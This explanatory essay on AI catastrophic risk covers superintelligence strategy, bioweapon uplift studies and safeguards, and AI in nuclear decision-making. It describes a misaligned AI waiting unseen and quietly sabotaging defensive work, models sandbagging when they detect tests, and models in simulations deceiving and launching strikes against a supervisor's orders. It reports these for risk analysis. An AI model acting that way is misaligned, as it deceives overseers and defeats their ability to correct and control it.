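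A superintelligence might wait before acting. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that once people have lost control, an AI would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is compatible with Sotos's claim, because his window comes before people lose control. But a patient AI could avoid arousing suspicion during that time, and people might let the window pass without realising they were in it.

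A superintelligence might also get around any particular defence. This objection came up in a debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others with one ending in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Buterin reasons that a world that can cure ageing by 2029 should also be able to protect its air, computers and decision-makers much better than today's world can.

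Demski replied that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people had thought of. Demski added that the defences would themselves come from AI. If the best AIs were all on the same side, they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a bad one.

In his essay, Buterin partly answers the first point by arguing that the defences need not be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would even partly fail could deter it. Some measures also block many routes of attack at once. Dismantling a nuclear warhead, for example, prevents anyone from launching it by any means.

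Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought that an AI would risk exposure if it sabotaged defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had missed a very good idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would ever agree on what such an omission meant. The company's employees might see the AI doing plenty of impressive defensive work and have no way to tell that it was leaving out the part that mattered.

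Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy if a rival AI on people's side helped in time. But he fears that power would already be too concentrated, and that AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, since building physical infrastructure takes years. They disagree mainly about how far ahead the leading AI would be and whether anybody trustworthy would have a comparable one. If a single AI already ran most of the defences, securing the hazards would do little good.

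### Securing hazards or restricting AI

Sotos recommends assuming the worst about whoever is in control and limiting what they could do with the peripheral systems. Securing hazards reduces $N$, and social measures that make people less likely to use them reduce $P$. American nuclear controls, for instance, aim to prevent any unauthorised person from launching a weapon. A superintelligence would have to get past them too, although nobody can test them against one.

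Vermeer similarly argues that the world could reduce extinction risk from any cause by having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting chemicals that heat the planet and improving pandemic surveillance. But Vermeer also supports investment in AI safety, partly because it would reduce lesser but more certain harms. Sotos considers superintelligence a secondary concern at most.

The main alternative is to restrict AI itself, which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that it would work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available systems are at most a few months behind the best ones. Governments would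 need ever tighter controls on research and downloadable models to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make those controls ineffective.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise expect restrictions to become less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and note that restrictions also impede beneficial uses. A few months' delay can still be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls such delays "adaptation buffers", which give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widespread.

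Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, governments could track dangerous materials, and security experts could look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Their precedent is the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites and people responded mostly by making software more secure, without restricting access to computers.

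Resilience is harder to organise, though, because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can quickly restrict a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record is poor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, argued more harshly in the discussion of Buterin's essay that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Securing everything is also impossible. Kokotajlo observes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour.

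Most of this case against restrictions concerns misuse. Even a short delay in building a superintelligence could matter more if the worry is that it might itself escape control. Buterin wants much stronger defences, but he also wants to slow the development of superintelligence. He thinks it would be less risky in ten years than in three because people would have longer to prepare.

Sotos's formula suggests another reason to do both. Suppose new safeguards cut the number of people who could end civilisation from 180,000 to 3,000, but did nothing to stop a superintelligence. The median lifetime would rise from 3.9 years to 231 without a hostile superintelligence, but only from 3.0 years to 13 with one. As people became better at protecting themselves from each other, a larger share of the remaining danger would come from the AI.

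## Could an AI contribute to a catastrophic pandemic?

An AI without a body cannot grow a virus, but it could advise or direct people who work in laboratories. Sotos's calculation depended on how many people are able to end civilisation, and a common worry is that AI will raise this number by helping people with biology. Researchers have tested this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with AI's help, usually compared with people who have only the internet. Whether any pandemic could kill everyone is a separate question.

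### From knowledge to release

Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have to get the knowledge, design the work, carry it out in a laboratory and release the result. The public health response would then have to fail.

Researchers mostly expect AI to matter in the first two stages, which consist of reading, reasoning and planning. Models are improving especially at design. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs, and that Anthropic acknowledged the danger as well as the promise. In the laboratory, an AI can give advice, but people or machines must do the work. Release also requires people to act, though an AI could help them plan. In the last stage, AI could reduce the harm, because health agencies can use it too.

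An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of succeeding at each of knowledge, design and release, but only a 2% chance in the laboratory. These numbers are invented. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 = 0.00016,$$

or about 1 in 6,000. If AI raised the chances for knowledge and design to 80%, the total would be 16 times as high but still only about 1 in 400. That would be reassuring if hardly anybody tried, and alarming if thousands did.

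How much AI helps also depends on who is using it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lone actors will gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and the physical work will still hold them back. An organised group can do more with the same information because its members pool their skills and equipment. Insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States already have experts, so AI adds relatively less to their abilities, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal because they also have specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

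### Tests on a screen

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, measures how well AI models help with practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that newer models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. The experts' score looks low partly because a question can have several correct statements, and the answer has to identify all of them.

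A model's score doesn't measure how much the model would help a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues therefore tested 57 people with little or no biology experience on problems from eight sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task in one of the two conditions.

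With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the problem sets using the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three. That comparison is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. The novices apparently didn't make full use of the models, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers.

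### Tests in a laboratory

Similar models made much less difference in hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus. The researchers taught them safety rules but not how to do the tasks.

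Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and every participant had received four hours of training in using AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to conclude that AI didn't help. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut participants' chances by about three quarters, or it could have more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

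*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, conducted before the results of the wet lab study were known. The respondents expected many more people to succeed than did, forecasting that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

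The models seem somewhat more helpful when partial progress is counted. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the best guess seems to be that those models helped those users modestly.

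Earlier studies were much smaller. The first three rows below come from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack on paper | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | Control group | No evidence of uplift |
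| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Internet only | Trend in favour of AI, but too few people to be sure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

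In RAND's exercise, eight judges scored the plans, and the median score was in the range for unworkable or problematic plans (AI CERTs). By contrast, in Anthropic's own trials in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model improved people's scores on a weapons-planning task by a factor of 2.53, which contributed to the company's decision to give that model stricter safeguards.

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing them directly because a written plan, a multiple-choice test and a laboratory procedure measure different things. The review recommends separate tests of how people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover when something fails.

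### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

A written question about a failed experiment already contains the details that matter, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice those details and know to ask about them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, which novices often can't do.

Some of the necessary skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is also "tacit knowledge", which people acquire by doing or watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed the models a picture of their work. Over the weeks, participants with access to AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became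 more confident that it would have helped them.

The AI's mistakes were a large part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND. They looked at a task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 participants with AI requested the right materials but only 12 of them completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on part.

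The participants' notebooks were evidence against that explanation. Many participants had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Nobody knows how the others would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. A similar trial today might well show more uplift.

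### Newer models and trained users

Both randomised laboratory trials studied novices, who are least able to spot an AI's errors. Evidence about trained scientists comes mostly from system cards, the reports AI companies publish about their models' abilities and safety.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, while admitting that it was difficult to be sure. It judged that the model had not reached the second.

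The company had asked experts to try to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any Anthropic model equal to a world-leading specialist. The experts considered most of the resulting scenarios feasible. This is worrying, although they were rating plans they had helped to shape. When a group of Anthropic's own science fellows tried something similar, reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible.

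That difference fits the laboratory trial, because the model made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Its first plans were too optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. It also rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people phrased the request.

In a harmless exercise, however, AI seemed to reduce the advantage of specialists. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI, and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The teams with specialists in plant disease scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The exercise was small, but it tested whether a team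 can do without a particular kind of expert, which the second threshold depends on.

A model below that threshold can still be of considerable help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was much less clear that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold than it had been for previous models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the November card for its successor. No team's plan in that exercise had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what the teams did in 16 hours. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the second threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have put it above. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September decision, notes that the newest automated test for the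 threshold dated from May.

OpenAI also has a threshold for biology, rating a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models have this rating. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent the same rating as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that the model was highly capable but that its biological abilities were not a distinct jump from those of earlier models.

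All of these tests could understate what models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that recent models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and might then perform worse than in ordinary use.

### An AI that recruits people

In the studies described so far, the participants used AI. They had a goal, asked the questions and decided what to do with the answers. None of the studies tested whether an AI with its own goal could recruit people to do laboratory work, as in Bostrom's plague scenario.

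They are only indirect evidence about that scenario. An AI looking for accomplices would have little reason to choose novices, so the novices' poor results are less reassuring here. Zhang and colleagues' models also did better alone, perhaps partly because users asked them bad questions, and an AI in charge would not have that problem.

On the other hand, trained biologists are more likely than novices to realise what they are working on. The AI's errors would also matter more, because somebody in the laboratory would have to notice if the model had guessed a figure. Anyone able to correct the plan would probably know enough to suspect its purpose.

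Automated equipment could reduce the need for accomplices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. The test used harmless organisms and was entirely simulated.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that tacit knowledge protects us, because text can't replace practice. Hong and colleagues' main result is the best evidence for this. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their SecureBio colleagues, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers being inexperienced. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow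 cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But very few completed all the core tasks, and the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Inexperience is therefore a real obstacle, but practice and better AI can both reduce it.

Very few people attempt biological attacks, which is also reassuring. AI CERTs, citing RAND, reports 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist incidents over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. The figure doesn't distinguish people who had no interest in such attacks from people who thought them too difficult, and AI could change the minds of the second group. It also leaves out accidents.

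Real cases of concern may look very different from a terrorist plot. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that Anthropic considered dangerous enough to block. The scientists didn't necessarily mean harm, but they were trained users, whom the randomised laboratory trials didn't cover.

Sceptics can also point out that AI helps defenders. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), says that AI is changing everyday public health work and disease surveillance. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also describes a large role for AI in defence, but says this will require secure access to the best AI systems, carefully prepared biological data and people trained in both fields. An attacker needs to succeed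 only once, whereas a health agency has to put these in place before an outbreak and keep paying for them even when there isn't one.

### A rehearsal for governments

RAND has used a fictional pandemic to study how the American government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The exercises in this series simulate a meeting of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

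The participants' recommendations depended on how they judged a few disputed issues. They had to decide whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They also had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress, and decide what should count as grounds for deterrence or escalation.

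Uplift studies could help with the first issue, but a government in the middle of a pandemic would have no time to run an eight-week trial and would have to act on the evidence it already had. Shenk and colleagues suggest preparing "playbooks" in advance, improving intelligence, and finding better ways to monitor who is acquiring dangerous capabilities. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whichever side of the argument about AI was right.

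The exercises are useful for revealing where officials would disagree. They can't show how likely such a pandemic is, because the scenario assumes it has already begun. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held a similar exercise with senior international leaders at the Munich Security Conference. It expects misuse to become easier as biological design tools improve, but concluded that practical solutions exist.

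### Safeguards

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and also block such requests with separate programs called classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some risky topics. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes caught harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, but still blocked research that could easily be used for harm (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

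Many biologists have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, so Anthropic lets biomedical research organisations apply for a less restricted version of its AI (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). A RAND team has proposed similar vetting for data, so that only legitimate scientists would use the datasets with the most potential for misuse. Vetting helps against strangers, but less against an insider who has already passed the checks.

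Model safeguards have improved but still need outside testing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards of the time. SecureBio found that an early test version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused a set of dangerous requests when its classifiers were off. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the versions with full safeguards had refused the requests throughout. The classifiers still worked when the model's own refusals did not, which shows the benefit of having more than one layer of safeguards.

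These measures work only on models that a company controls. Someone who downloads a model can remove its restrictions, and refusals are no defence against an AI that is itself pursuing the harmful goal. In those cases, companies that make synthetic DNA can still help by screening both orders and customers. Screening makes it harder to turn a digital design into physical material, whether a person or an AI produced the design. Gounder points to gaps in American rules on both DNA screening and risky research, so this protection depends partly on companies choosing to screen.

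If other measures fail to prevent an outbreak, disease surveillance gives people more time to limit the spread, whether the cause is natural, a laboratory accident or an attack. The Commission on Biodefense recommends much wider genetic sequencing, combined with digital monitoring and forecasting, so that health agencies can notice an unfamiliar pathogen early.

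## Could an AI contribute to nuclear war?

Nine countries already have nuclear weapons and the crews to fire them, so an AI's accomplices would not need to do any laboratory work. The AI would only have to influence a decision to use the weapons. Most published scenarios therefore involve the people who make that decision or supply the information for it.

### From warning to decision

Satellites and radars watch for missile launches. When they raise an alarm, military staff check it against other evidence to judge whether it is real. Officers then brief the country's leader and present options, most of them prepared in advance. If the leader orders a strike, crews check that the order is genuine before they act. A long-range missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, so a leader under attack might have only minutes to decide. A leader who was losing a conventional war and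 considering using nuclear weapons first would have more time.

The people who assess warnings of an attack and pass them on matter a great deal. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles than the system showed, and correctly reported a false alarm.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for connecting the armed forces' information systems. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly in the second, where it would sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. This could bring AI closer to the evidence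 a leader would see, though it wouldn't put an AI in charge of a launch.

### Advice and deception

An AI adviser could affect a leader's choice without any harmful aim. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive computer-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. If a menu lists four kinds of strike, the leader may not think of phoning the other side. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. An officer in Petrov's position might find it harder to dismiss an alarm that came with a fluent explanation of why it was real.

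An AI with aims of its own could deliberately exploit the same trust. Fujimoto and Benz cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 language models in simulated settings. The models deceived without being instructed to and even launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this behavior.

Real officials have other advisers and sources of information, which those simulations couldn't reproduce. To start a war by deception, an AI would have to mislead several people who could each check the facts. Misleading them would be easier if they all relied on the same system.

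### Access and speed

The AI agents that broke into outside networks in 2026 reached ordinary targets, such as a health statistics portal. Nuclear command systems are much better protected, because governments keep them separate from the public internet and people have to confirm orders. Taking direct control of nuclear weapons is therefore probably the hardest way for an AI to contribute to nuclear war.

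Software could also help cause a nuclear crisis from outside those systems. Kimball fears that autonomous conventional weapons, with AI choosing the targets, could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. Kimball writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes that war as a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers. The war lasted days, and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

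Speed is a less dramatic danger. Kimball expects AI to leave less time for human judgment, as American, Chinese and Russian forces race to gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". But faster analysis could also give a leader more time to think. Suppose a leader has 12 minutes to respond to an alarm, and analysts need eight of them. Software that finishes the analysis in two minutes leaves the leader ten minutes instead of four. If the rival's AI-assisted forces then cut the total to five minutes, the leader has only three, which is less than before either side adopted AI. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses whether better data and decision support reduce nuclear risk or just make escalation faster and harder to follow.

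### Hidden forces and deterrence

Deterrence means persuading possible attackers that an attack would do them more harm than good. Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear powers came to rely on a "secure second strike", the assurance that they could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Governments therefore hide some of their weapons, for example on submarines. If AI could find these weapons by combining data from many sensors, a surprise attack might begin to look feasible.

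Finding most of them would not be enough. Suppose a country has ten hidden submarines, any one of which could retaliate, and its rival has the same chance $p$ of finding each. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is

$$P(\text{all found}) = p^{10}.$$

This is 0.1% if $p$ is 50%, 35% if $p$ is 90%, and 90% if $p$ is 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show how deterrence could survive large improvements in detection and then weaken quickly. Real searches might not be independent, because a new detection method could expose every submarine at once, and a countermeasure could hide them all again.

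A superintelligence could increase the danger of nuclear war just by seeming likely to find a country's nuclear-armed submarines. A government cannot see how well its rival's AI works. If it suspects that its hidden weapons are exposed, it may build more of them or plan to launch sooner after a warning, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

Governments could also come to fear a rival's progress in AI itself. Fujimoto and Benz discuss Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) in which states would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The proposal is modeled on nuclear deterrence. But if one nuclear power sabotaged another's AI project, it might start the kind of crisis that deterrence is meant to prevent.

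### Language models as national leaders

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) made the decisions as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

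Every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them as descriptions without numbers. Sometimes an accident rule replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident was told it was unintended.

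Accounts of the results have confused threatening nuclear weapons with using them, partly because Payne gives 95% for both. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) opens with threats in 95% of scenarios, then quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. A tactical strike is a limited attack on a military target, whereas a strategic strike threatens an enemy's cities and its survival as a state. The table gives the figures from Payne's paper.

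| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Games in which at least one side did so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reached the threshold for tactical use | 64% | 86% | 79% | 95% |
| Reached the threshold for strategic threats | 36% | 64% | 29% | 76% |

Both sides engaged in signalling in 95% of games. The figures for tactical use probably overstate how often models fired a weapon, because they include every step above the threshold, and two of those steps, a strategic threat and a final warning, involve no strike.

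All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which each side had been told to expect a surprise attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, withdrawing or surrendering. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. This gave up nothing a side had held at the start, though many people would call it a withdrawal. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

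GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it usually went no further than moving tactical weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it typically peaked between a strategic threat and a final warning, and it won 75% of the games. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

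The game gave the models good reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, players read that whoever hesitated would face annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that allies would defect if a leader backed down. Those rules make the models' refusal to make concessions less surprising. But they don't fully explain the models' behavior, because GPT-5.2 often held back while it was losing and Claude never reached all-out war.

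Payne suggests that models may lack the horror that has helped to stop people from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Alternatively, the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because it has never faced enough pressure. No people played the same game, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding, and all three models now have more capable successors.

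### Asking models for a recommendation

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of giving them a game to win. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published 151 scenarios in August 2026. Seventy-six are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about whether a country should build nuclear weapons, stop another country from building them, or join an arms control agreement.

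The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts from the scenarios. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using it, and the force could be conventional or nuclear.

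Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of escalation responses, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Baidu's ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest; both models are Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of responses, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be very different. Consistent models are not necessarily restrained, however, since Gemini was the most consistent on these prompts.

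Answers also depended on which country was making the decision. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the differences may be sensible. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic strike significantly increased the rate for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Language may matter too. The benchmark was entirely in English, but the researchers cite Touchent (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

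The fixed list of options may have affected the results. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses. In those responses, they mostly combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. This is a mild version of Kimball's worry about menus, although the listed options covered most of what the models suggested.

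### Why the two studies give such different numbers

At least one side reached the threshold for tactical use in 95% of Payne's games, whereas models in the benchmark recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses. Part of the gap is arithmetic. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so there were about 32 chances to use a weapon. If each chance had an independent 2% probability, the share of games with at least one use would be

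$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{32} \approx 48\%.$$

Differences in design probably explain much of the rest. Payne's models faced an opponent that struck back, remembered past betrayals and was competing for a score. The benchmark's questions were separate, and the answers had no consequences. The benchmark repeats each question and changes one thing at a time, so it is better for comparing models and seeing how stable their answers are. Payne's games can show how a crisis develops over many decisions.

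Neither design measures whether an AI has an aim of starting a war, because in both, people wrote the crisis, assigned the model a role and supplied a list of actions. The model may pick a nuclear strike because it is playing that role, or pick restraint because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers would learn more about an AI's own aims by watching what it did when nobody had asked it to manage a crisis, but a system capable of planning a war might also be capable of hiding the plan.

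The results are more relevant to the risk of a model giving a leader bad advice, but they are only indirect evidence, because neither study tested whether a leader would follow a model's recommendation. Jensen and colleagues list that as future work, along with collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. In an earlier wargame by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which had no nuclear options, language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

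### Would human control be enough?

The best reason to doubt that an AI could contribute to nuclear war is that governments are reluctant to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

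New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons unlikely, and argues that nuclear weapons are where leaders would be most likely to refuse to hand over control. Separate networks and human checks on orders provide further protection. Military organisations also change slowly, and Perry World House argues that how fast they can absorb AI matters more than how fast it improves. Even a hostile AI might have a reason to avoid nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and data centres it depends on.

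These are good reasons to think that an AI is unlikely to launch missiles by itself, but they are less reassuring about the other routes. A leader can keep full control of the final order and still act on a false warning or a poor list of options. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* therefore calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Petrov was useful because he had his own reason to doubt the machine. A person in the loop who approves whatever the system recommends adds little protection.

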